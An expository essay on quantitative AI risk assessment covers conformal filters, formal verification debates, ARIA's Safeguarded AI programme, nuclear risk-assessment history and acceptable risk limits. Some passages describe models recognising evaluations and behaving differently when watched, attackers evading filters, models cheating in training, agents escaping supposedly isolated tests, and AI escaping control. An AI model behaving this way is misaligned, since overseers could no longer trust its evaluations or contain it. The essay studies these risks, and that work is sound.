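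This works even if the scoring program is poor, though a poor one will block more harmless requests. But the 5% is an average, so the filter could miss nearly every dangerous request on a rare subject and still meet the guarantee. Conformal methods also need large samples to guarantee very low miss rates. With n examples, the lowest nonzero miss rate this method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a rate of one in 100 million would take about 100 million dangerous requests.

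The guarantee also assumes that test and deployment data are alike, so that a new request is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If attackers learn to write requests that score lower than all 99 examples, the filter will miss all of those requests. Statisticians can correct for a known change in the mix of requests by giving some examples more weight, but not for a kind of request that is missing from the examples.

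### When deployment differs from the test

A large number of trials may provide much less independent evidence than it seems to. A developer could reach 300 million trials by running 1,000 prompts 300,000 times each. If none failed, this would show that failures on those prompts are extremely rare. But it would count as only 1,000 trials for estimating the share of all prompts that reliably cause failure, so the upper limit on that share would be 0.3%.

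Conditions also change after testing. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from test results in another. A developer may connect a released AI model to new tools, or businesses may give it instructions that nobody tested.

Users who adapt can make an accurate test result irrelevant. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary request in 100 million. Then somebody publishes a prompt that makes it fail half the time, and one request in 10,000 uses that prompt. Without any change to the model, the overall failure rate becomes 5,000 times higher, at about one in 20,000.

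The assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use is harder to check, because the model may recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well be better at this. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though it won't necessarily do so.

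Suppose a model would fail only when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognises 99% of 300 million tests, only 3 million provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The upper limit on the failure probability is then one in a million instead of one in 100 million, even if those 3 million are typical of real use. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests can give an upper limit.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this with a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every situation the model could meet in use. Researchers would estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour over that distribution. Methods based on activations might help because they don't require anyone to find an input that the model mistakes for real use. But Wu and Hilton, and later Parulekar and Liu, tried such methods only on single tokens from models with at most four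 layers.

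## Whether formal guarantees hold outside the model

A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, so nobody has to run 300 million trials or hide from a model that it is being tested. But the assumptions have to be true, and Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can write true ones for the most important dangers. He argues that no engineered system in use today comes with a proof that it is safe in the physical world. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so companies would probably have produced some by now if they were practical.

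Omohundro accepts this as some evidence that the problem is hard. But he expects that over the coming decade AI will create much stronger attackers and much better mathematicians, which would make proofs more necessary and easier to produce.

### What engineers proved about a Mars lander

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that its software would not fail because of flaws in the code. Dickson points out that they proved nothing about the landing. A defective transistor could still have stopped the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

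A similar gap exists inside any computer. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes the layers beneath a program's source code. A compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, can introduce bugs. The chip can leak secrets through physical effects, such as how long a calculation takes. Often the only description of how a type of processor behaves is a prose manual hundreds of pages long, which manufacturers sometimes interpret differently. A proof that the source code is correct therefore applies to an idealised machine. Engineers can extend the proof down one layer at a time, but the lowest layer is always a physical object, whose behaviour they can establish only by measuring it.

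### Putting harm into a formula

Dickson argues that nobody can define misinformation precisely enough to prove that a chatbot won't produce any, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise in general. They suggest defining harm separately for each use, or checking a system against several definitions at once.

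Engineers might prove that an insulin pump never delivers more than 5 units in an hour. This limit is easy to formalise, unlike "never harms the patient", but 4 units could still harm a patient who has skipped a meal. The proof covers only the dose, so a doctor still has to judge which doses are safe for which patients.

Using several definitions guards against a mistake in any one of them, but it can also rule out useful actions, as when a rule against damaging tissue forbids surgery. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for ARIA's research programme, Ammann suggests a specification that compares the chance of a bad outcome if the system acts with the chance if it does nothing. If a patient has a 10% chance of dying without an operation and a 3% chance with it, the operation passes. But a system that withheld a cure would also pass, because doing nothing is the baseline.

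Dickson seems right that nobody can yet formalise harm in general. But his objection is much weaker against a guarantee about a dose, a login or a list of pathogens, because a narrow rule is useful there even though it leaves out most of what people care about.

### Bodies, crowds and adversaries

Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from a detailed description of the body. Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

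Omohundro replies that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that engineers are translating their own models into formal languages. This addresses the objection that the rules are unknown, but not the objection about starting data. Knowing the rules also doesn't make it possible to simulate a body.

A better reply is that a safety proof doesn't need an accurate simulation. One commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks a broader proposal than the one its supporters made, which included DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine needs no model of the human body because it only has to compare each order with a list, though it gives no protection against a virus that isn't on the list. The commenter is only partly right, because Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss bounding the risk from any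 DNA sequence, and Dickson's objection does apply to that.

For people's behaviour, the equivalent is a conservative world model, which allows for more than people will actually do. Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when it touches someone. The model assumes that people move at no more than 2.5 metres per second, in any direction. The robot's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, and it can stop within 0.8 seconds of detecting a person. The gap between them can shrink by at most

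(2.5 + 1.5) × 0.8 = 3.2 metres

before the robot stands still. If it brakes whenever anyone comes within 3.2 metres, and its sensors work, it meets the specification. Nobody had to predict where people would walk. The price is that the robot will hardly move in a crowded warehouse. To allow for someone running at 6 metres per second, it would have to brake at 6 metres.

This works because walking speed has a limit. The effects of a paragraph of text have no comparable limit, since a reader might ignore it, build something from it or post it to millions of people. A model that allowed for all of these possibilities would rule out nearly every answer a chatbot could give.

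A formal proof can account for adversaries, at least for software. An attacker on a network can only send bits, so a proof that a program withstands attacks can cover every message the attacker might send, including those that no tester would think of. But an AI agent with internet access needs a proof that it can't attack other systems. That would require a description of every system the agent might reach, including flaws that nobody has discovered.

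### Networks too large to verify

Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks. The usual one is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. For an image x and a small number r, the network must give the same answer for every image x′ in which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every pixel i

According to the Longterm Wiki, the most advanced results of this kind cover networks orders of magnitude smaller than the leading AI models, which have billions of parameters. Local robustness doesn't establish that the answer is right, and it covers only the neighbourhood of inputs somebody chose to check.

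Size matters because many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input. Thirty units have about a billion on-off patterns, and 300 have more patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers avoid checking each pattern by calculating a range for every unit, but this loses information. Suppose two units copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each unit's range calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1. That range is correct but too loose to be useful, and ranges tend to get looser with each layer.

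Omohundro's answer is to design systems that people can verify, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that analyzes a network trained to add numbers, works out its algorithm and writes it in Python. His team then proved that the Python version adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls it a toy example. Everyone knows what addition should do, and it has a short algorithm, but no one knows whether a language model's answers come from anything similarly compact.

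Another approach is to leave the network unverified and prove a guarantee about the system that contains it. Ammann describes a system in which a backup controller takes over if a monitor detects that the main controller is about to leave the safe range. The guarantee covers all three components together, and the backup can be simple enough to verify.

Engineers can also look for one fact about the network that settles everything else. Suppose a neural network controls a power grid that should run at 50 hertz and must not stray from that by more than 0.2 hertz when measured once a second. The engineers prove that whenever the deviation is within this limit, the network's response shrinks it by at least a fifth in the next second. They assume that disturbances add at most 0.04 hertz in that time. The new deviation is then at most

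0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.2 hertz

and the same reasoning covers the second after that, and every later one. They have ruled out an unlimited number of futures by checking a narrow range of inputs. Ammann calls the mathematical object behind such an argument a certificate, and stresses that a certificate is much cheaper to check than to find. For complicated systems, researchers can train a second network to find it. But if a large power station fails and the disturbance exceeds 0.04 hertz, the argument breaks down.

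### When an assumption fails

Dickson describes supporters of guaranteed safe AI as mostly seeking proofs of zero failures. But their definition also allows a nonzero bound on failures, or even an estimate of that bound that becomes reliable only as computing power grows. These weaker guarantees are easier to reach, but they depend on the world model just as much as a proof of zero failures does.

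If there is a 1% chance that an assumption is false, even a perfect proof can't guarantee a probability of harm below 1%. Analysts have to estimate that chance, and for most systems they must rely on the same kind of judgement and patchy data as in any other risk model. Proof and estimation are therefore better used together than as alternatives. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine strict guarantees with probabilities.

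In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from tests that their developers believed were isolated. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes how security incidents during testing increased pressure on governments to regulate.

Supporters propose several ways to reduce the danger from false assumptions. Ammann wants monitors that compare what a system observes with what its world model predicts, and raise an alarm when the two differ. ARIA pays an independent team to attack software that other teams have verified, because the specification may be incomplete, attackers may use a route missing from the list of threats, or a trusted part may fail. Both measures help most with errors that can be detected before they cause damage.

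Dickson also argues that even if a proof about a DNA synthesiser is flawless, a buyer can't easily tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes. Someone may have changed the wiring or added a backdoor. With a chatbot, the user can't inspect the machine at all. He concludes that guarantees would require intensive and continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Ammann treats the question as open and lists cryptographic methods that might let a company prove a claim about its system without revealing the system. Until someone solves this problem, it seems premature to hope that rival countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other.

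### Proofs written by AI

Verification used to take too much work to be practical for most software. The 9,300 lines of seL4 took about 27 person-years to verify, according to ARIA's call for proposals. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because the effort has tended to grow faster than the size of the program.

In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) describes an American military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. The programme built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

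AI is making proofs easier to find. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs that a computer could check. A 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites tested whether general-purpose language models could write programs and prove that they met formal specifications. Across more than 12,000 specifications, the models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for writing verified code. Newer models may well do better. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that checking proofs by program also makes it harder for models to cheat in training, since passing a few tests is no longer enough.

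However, the benchmark supplied the specifications, and choosing the right one is often the harder task. Ammann's letter describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is impressive for a real piece of software, but a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem without compressing anything. The checking program can't detect what a specification leaves out, so a person has to.

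Cyberattacks would continue even if all software were perfectly verified, because some rely on deceiving people or compromising a supplier. ARIA cites estimates that attacks using neither method account for only 30–40% of the total cost of attacks, so proofs about code could remove at most that share.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a British programme to which ARIA has committed £59 million. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped that this would build support for a rule that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams across the UK would develop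 methods for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

ARIA had set aside £18 million for an organisation that would train AI to use the programme's tools. That November, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled the competition because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and thought he would probably have picked no winner. The money went to the tools instead, which are meant to let many AI agents build mathematical models and check proofs at scale.

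ARIA later also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that the most dangerous dual-use systems had become openly available, which the original plan had assumed might not happen. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

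By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight security projects with £22 million, on targets ranging from containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify for six weeks, then face a week of attacks. One of the earlier teams had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA had not yet reported a system in everyday use with a quantitative safety guarantee.

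ARIA's change moved the programme towards software, where Dickson's objections are weakest, and postponed the harder test of guarantees about the physical world. ARIA did not say it made the change because such guarantees had proved impossible, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right. If the security projects succeed, they will be good evidence about verified code but only slight evidence about verified AI.

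### How far guarantees could reach

| | Example | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible now | A security-critical program of about 10,000 lines meets its specification | A complete specification, and hardware that works as described |
| Feasible for narrow systems | A robot or grid controller stays within set limits, or a DNA synthesiser refuses listed sequences | Working sensors, realistic limits on disturbances, a complete list, no tampering |
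| Conjecture | A general-purpose AI with internet access doesn't seriously harm people | A formal definition of harm, and a world model that covers bodies, societies and other computers |

The two sides agree on more of this table than their rhetoric suggests. Dickson expects verification to make cars and drones safer, and wants more of it for the code that runs power plants. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) also likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. Omohundro says his main aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is largely a matter of software and hardware.

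They disagree about whether AI itself could bring the last row within reach. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would give major help against serious threats only once it was far more intelligent than people, which would be too late. He argues that human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, and that it isn't obvious that adding many more experts of the same ability would be enough. His prediction already looks too pessimistic for cyberattacks, since models well short of that level can write verified code, but it still stands for engineered viruses and misinformation. Those problems still lack a world model and a specification, while the recent progress has been in finding proofs, and a checking program can't detect a false world model.

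## Whether imperfect numbers improve decisions, and what risk is acceptable

For most advanced AI systems, nobody can yet prove a useful bound on the risk or run enough tests to rule out very rare disasters. Anyone who wants a number has to accept an estimate that may be badly wrong. American nuclear regulators faced the same choice fifty years ago. They published an estimate, then withdrew their support for it, but later made the method behind it part of their work.

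### Estimating an accident that had never happened

In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the worst accident a reactor might have. The consequences looked alarming, and nobody could say how likely they were. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), some experts refused to give a probability because they thought doing so would support the idea that it could be known.

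In the 1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year. At the lower probability, a reactor would typically run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. Atomic Energy Commission officials didn't believe the estimates, and blamed the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts at once. NASA also adopted fault trees that decade, then began to back away from them because the numbers were so uncertain.

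The AEC tried again in 1972 and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. According to the American Nuclear Society, Stephen Hanauer, the official who recruited him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the AEC led more than 50 people on the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The team analysed two plants with event trees, which began with faults such as a broken pipe, and fault trees, which were built from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. They added up the frequencies of all the branches that ended in a meltdown. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the total was about one complete meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The team then estimated how the radioactive material would spread and how many people it would harm.

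The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, published the final report in October 1975. Its press release said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The head of the AEC had earlier told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Unlike poker odds, which can be calculated from the deck, the estimated odds of a meltdown depended on patchy data and a list of accidents that might be incomplete.

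### What the regulator withdrew

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's meltdown probability was too high or too low. They were certain that its uncertainty range was too narrow, but couldn't say by how much.

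The reviewers found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had handled common-cause failures poorly, which made the estimate too low. It had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which made the estimate too high. The team lacked data for many inputs, used some incorrect statistical methods and carried uncertainties through the calculation inconsistently. The reviewers struggled to follow any single calculation through the report, which made it hard to check.

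Lewis and colleagues still called the method sound. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. For example, if a country's reactors had run for 500 reactor-years without a meltdown, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one in 170 per reactor-year from that record alone. An estimate as low as one in 20,000 would therefore depend mostly on the model.

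In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also told its staff to find out which licensing decisions had relied on the study. The 1975 summary misled people because it presented an official estimate as settled fact and left out most of the uncertainty.

The NRC (1979) supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in the same statement that newspapers reported as a repudiation of the study. It allowed staff to use PRA to compare accidents or designs, but not to estimate a system's absolute chance of failure without adequate data. Staff also could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a decision.

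Estimates can be good enough to rank risks even when they are too uncertain to show whether the total risk is acceptable. Suppose analysts estimate that small leaks cause 30 meltdowns per million reactor-years and large leaks cause 3, and that each figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Small leaks then cause between 10 and 90, and large leaks between 1 and 9, so small leaks deserve attention first whatever the true values are. But the total could be anywhere between 11 and 99, so the analysts couldn't tell whether the plant met a limit of 50.

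### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, cooling pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the backup pumps didn't work either. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because their instruments were misleading, and they later shut down pumps that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted, though the accident exposed the public to little radiation.

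Rasmussen's team had not identified this sequence, and had studied a different make of reactor. But they had found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk of a meltdown, at a time when safety work concentrated on large pipe breaks. This was the study's most useful result, but the NRC had publicised the study's least reliable number instead. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect the finding about leaks and human error.

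The accident supports the study's ranking of dangers much better than its total. As an illustration, the chance of at least one meltdown in 500 reactor-years would be about 2.5% if meltdowns happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 39% if they happened once in 1,000. A meltdown in that period would therefore be about 16 times as likely at the higher rate. The comparison is rough because the study's figure was for a complete meltdown and this one was partial.

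Overselling the first estimate nearly discredited PRA as a method. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) describes PRA as dead for the two months before the accident. Thomas Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled that the January statement had "a chilling effect on the staff".

### How the method entered regulation

Two official inquiries into Three Mile Island called for more study of accident probabilities, but the NRC moved slowly. A 1984 review estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and acknowledged that nobody could check this directly because there had been too few accidents. The uncertainty was about a factor of ten for accidents that began inside the plant. The true frequency of accidents caused by earthquakes, fires or floods could be 10 to 30 times higher or lower than the estimate.

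The NRC used the method anyway, mainly to look for weaknesses. In 1988, it asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses and encouraged operators to use PRA. Two years later, a more thorough study of five plants put the likelihood of a core melt between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per plant per year. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA alongside the older rules, which still require a plant to withstand a prescribed list of accidents and have several layers of protection.

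The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) records the best evidence that these estimates improved decisions. By 1985, the NRC credited them with revealing weaknesses at individual plants that operators could fix with cheap procedural changes and minor design changes. It is hard to tell how much the numbers themselves contributed, since a careful search for ways the plants could fail would have found some of the same faults. But a list of possible accidents couldn't have shown that small leaks mattered more than large ones without an estimate of how often each would happen.

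The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that plant owners' assessments covered damage to the reactor core but ignored the used fuel stored in pools, and that the NRC required the calculations without setting minimum standards for them. The NRC replied in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade"* that the rate of common-cause failures had fallen significantly. It also defended using PRA to remove requirements that add little safety. Removing a requirement calls for better evidence than adding one, because wrongly adding a backup pump only wastes the operator's money, while wrongly removing one makes the plant more dangerous.

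### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Rasmussen's team could look up failure rates for many of a reactor's parts. Even when a part was new, there was often something similar to learn from. Paté-Cornell notes that the US Navy's submarine reactors provided the best experience for the first nuclear power plants. An AI model has no parts with failure rates to look up, and the nearest substitute is the record of an earlier, less capable model.

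No engineer could judge from experience how often a reactor would melt down, but engineers could estimate it by combining thousands of measurements in a fault tree. Most AI risk models use expert judgements as inputs, and multiplying these won't necessarily give a better estimate of the overall risk than asking the experts for one directly.

Reactors stay in service for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. A criminal using AI would also look for the weakest point in a system's defences, whereas pipe failures in a nuclear plant aren't deliberate.

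The nuclear estimates still had serious gaps. Robert Budnitz, one of Lewis's reviewers, said 40 years later that the Reactor Safety Study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". But the study dealt almost entirely with accidents that began inside a plant running at full power. Lewis and colleagues weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed, and in 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. Lists of AI accidents probably have larger gaps.

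An earlier failure may be a closer parallel to AI. In 1953, a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors, proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from the chain of small failures leading to it. Eight months later, the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic results. Its staff couldn't imagine all the paths to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics. Rasmussen began his work almost two decades later.

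Lewis and colleagues advised that where data are poor, analysts should still map how accidents could unfold, but should state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressed to quantify what they can't. For AI, this means using risk models to find paths to harm and compare safeguards, but being much more reluctant to publish an estimate of total risk.

### Limits in other industries

Some decisions require an estimate of total risk because they depend on whether the risk is low enough to proceed. Other industries have set numerical limits for this purpose. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule for aircraft. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe nuclear limits in several countries, and What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives the American goals for people who live near a plant. For AI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed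 a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. Häggström (2025) reports in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that Aaronson puts his own at 2%.

| Who set the level | Event | Highest acceptable probability or rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation regulator | Failure that prevents a safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour |
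| US nuclear regulator | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| French nuclear regulator | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 100,000 | Reactor-year |
| US nuclear regulator | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million | Reactor-year |
| US nuclear regulator (a goal) | Early death of someone living within a mile of a plant | 1 in 2 million | Person per year |
| Aaronson (a personal view) | Human extinction from AI | 1 in 50 | All further AI development |

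What a risk limit applies to matters as much as its size. A hundred reactors that each just met the American limit for core damage would together have one such accident every hundred years on average, or one every thousand years if they just met the French limit. For AI, a limit could apply to each release, each company or each year. Some researchers want a limit of one in 100 million for each release. If companies released 50 models a year, the total risk under that limit could reach one in two million a year.

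The events also differ enormously in severity. Suppose airliners fly 30 million hours a year, just meet the limit, and lose 200 people in each crash. They would average 0.03 crashes and 6 deaths a year. With eight billion people alive, the probability of extinction would have to stay below about one in 1.3 billion a year to keep expected deaths equally low. Aaronson's 2%, spread evenly over a century, is about one in 5,000 a year, or 1.6 million expected deaths.

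No plausible change to these assumptions would close the gap. But equal expected deaths is only one possible standard. People who give extra weight to extreme losses would demand an even lower limit for AI, while those who expect AI to save millions of lives would accept a higher one, just as societies accept more risk from surgery than from toys.

The American nuclear safety goal instead limits the risk of early death from a reactor accident, for people near a plant, to a thousandth of their risk of dying in other accidents. This works for a danger that adds slightly to risks people already face. It gives less guidance on extinction, because there is no agreed figure for the background risk.

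Britain relies less on fixed numbers. A nuclear operator must show that any further reduction in risk would cost disproportionately more than it was worth. A similar rule might suit AI, since a developer could compare safeguards without defending one fixed limit. The developer would still have to estimate the risk, because halving a risk of one in a hundred is worth far more than halving a risk of one in a million.

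### The Compton constant

In May 2025, Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. He said it was not enough for them to say "we feel good about it". He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

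In the paper behind the proposal, Tegmark and three of his MIT students define the constant as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The definition assumes that somebody has built such an AI, so the constant isn't the overall chance of a catastrophe. If there were a 20% chance that anyone built one this century, a constant of 90% would mean an 18% chance that one was built and escaped control.

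Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Compton said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. The physicists could base such a calculation on a theory of nuclear reactions. Häggström points out that the report on the problem still ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

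No comparable theory predicts whether people could control a machine much more intelligent than they are. A company could still calculate a Compton constant from a model of how well weaker systems supervise stronger ones, but the result's accuracy would depend on whether the model held for systems far more capable than any yet tested. Tegmark hopes that a consensus on the figure among several companies would create the political will for global safety rules, and it might well do so even if the figure were wrong.

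### Risk without consent

Even if the companies agreed that the risk was 1%, somebody would still have to decide whether that was low enough. Häggström, a mathematician, compares the situation to a taxi ride in which a bridge is starting to open and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse. The taxi driver does ask first, though, while the people at risk from AI have had almost no say.

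Häggström wants collective consent to the risks of AI, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think that everyone on Earth must agree before a company releases a model. In medicine, a patient can refuse a treatment, but if every individual could veto a technology that affects everyone, technological progress would stop.

He gives no specific limit but places it far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. At a risk of one in a million, releasing a model would kill 8,000 people on average. He considers this a serious reason against the release but not a decisive one, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

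He also warns against applying a limit such as Aaronson's to one model at a time. If each release carried a separate 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be just under half. Aaronson's 2% covers continued AI development as a whole, so the risk allowed for each release would have to be much smaller.

Aaronson makes the serious argument that some risk is acceptable because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Suppose those threats carry a 5% chance of extinction without advanced AI and 2% with it. If AI itself adds an independent 2%, the total falls from 5% to about 4%. But if AI cuts the risk from other threats only to 4%, the total rises to about 6%. The case for a 2% limit therefore also depends on the risk from other threats with and without advanced AI, and these two probabilities are at least as hard to estimate as the risk from AI itself.

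Even if the argument is correct, the objection about consent remains. A surgeon who is sure that an operation will help still has to ask the patient. Häggström's remedy also has a problem, because an election in the United States could authorise American companies to take a risk that would fall mostly on people elsewhere.

### Keeping the estimate apart from the limit

Estimating a risk and deciding how much of it to accept are different tasks. Paté-Cornell argues that the decision maker's preferences should influence only the decision, not the estimate. A biologist may know how much an AI model helps someone make a virus, but that knowledge doesn't give them special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

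Behrens and Özcan find that in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. AI developers mostly set their own acceptable level and assess their own systems against it. The Reactor Safety Study is a warning about this arrangement, because AEC officials wanted to convince the public that reactors were safe, and the commission had told Congress that the study would inform a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents.

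The separation is never complete, because analysts can build caution into their estimates. Lewis and colleagues found that Rasmussen's team, although asked for a realistic figure, had often chosen cautious values for uncertain inputs, as regulators do. Suppose an analyst's best estimate of a risk is one in 10,000, but the analyst reports one in 1,000 to be safe. If a government then adds its own tenfold margin, it will treat the risk as one in 100 without knowing that caution has been counted twice. Analysts can avoid this by reporting their best estimate and its range, and leaving the safety margin to whoever sets the limit.

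## Where researchers in different countries stand

Governments and AI companies are unlikely to rely much on risk estimates if researchers don't accept the methods behind them. It is hard to tell how many researchers do, because surveys have mostly asked about related questions and joint statements include only what their signatories could agree on. Researchers who publish their own views may not be typical of their field, let alone their country.

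### What surveys have asked

No known survey asks AI researchers directly whether they trust quantitative risk assessment. One of the closest is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), conducted in spring 2023, before the large developers had published frameworks built on capability thresholds. Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied and rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do.

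Almost all respondents (98%) agreed that companies should "identify, analyze, and evaluate risks from powerful models before deploying them". But a company could do this with a risk model, a safety case or a set of capability tests, so the result doesn't show support for any particular method. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey.

The experts were much less sure about adopting an established risk management framework, such as the international standard ISO 31000. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support was 1.0, compared with 1.9 for risk assessment in general, and a quarter of respondents chose "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues think many of them had never heard of these frameworks, which would mean that even leading AI safety specialists knew little about the tradition risk modellers want to borrow from.

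None of the 50 statements mentioned numerical estimates. When asked what was missing, a few respondents proposed that companies build realistic models of catastrophes, publicly predict how often harmful incidents will happen, and publish an annual report comparing predicted impacts with actual ones. Only one or two people made each suggestion, so although the idea was around in 2023, these responses don't show that it was popular.

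Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did ask for numbers in a larger and more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They consulted 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about on a list of 24.

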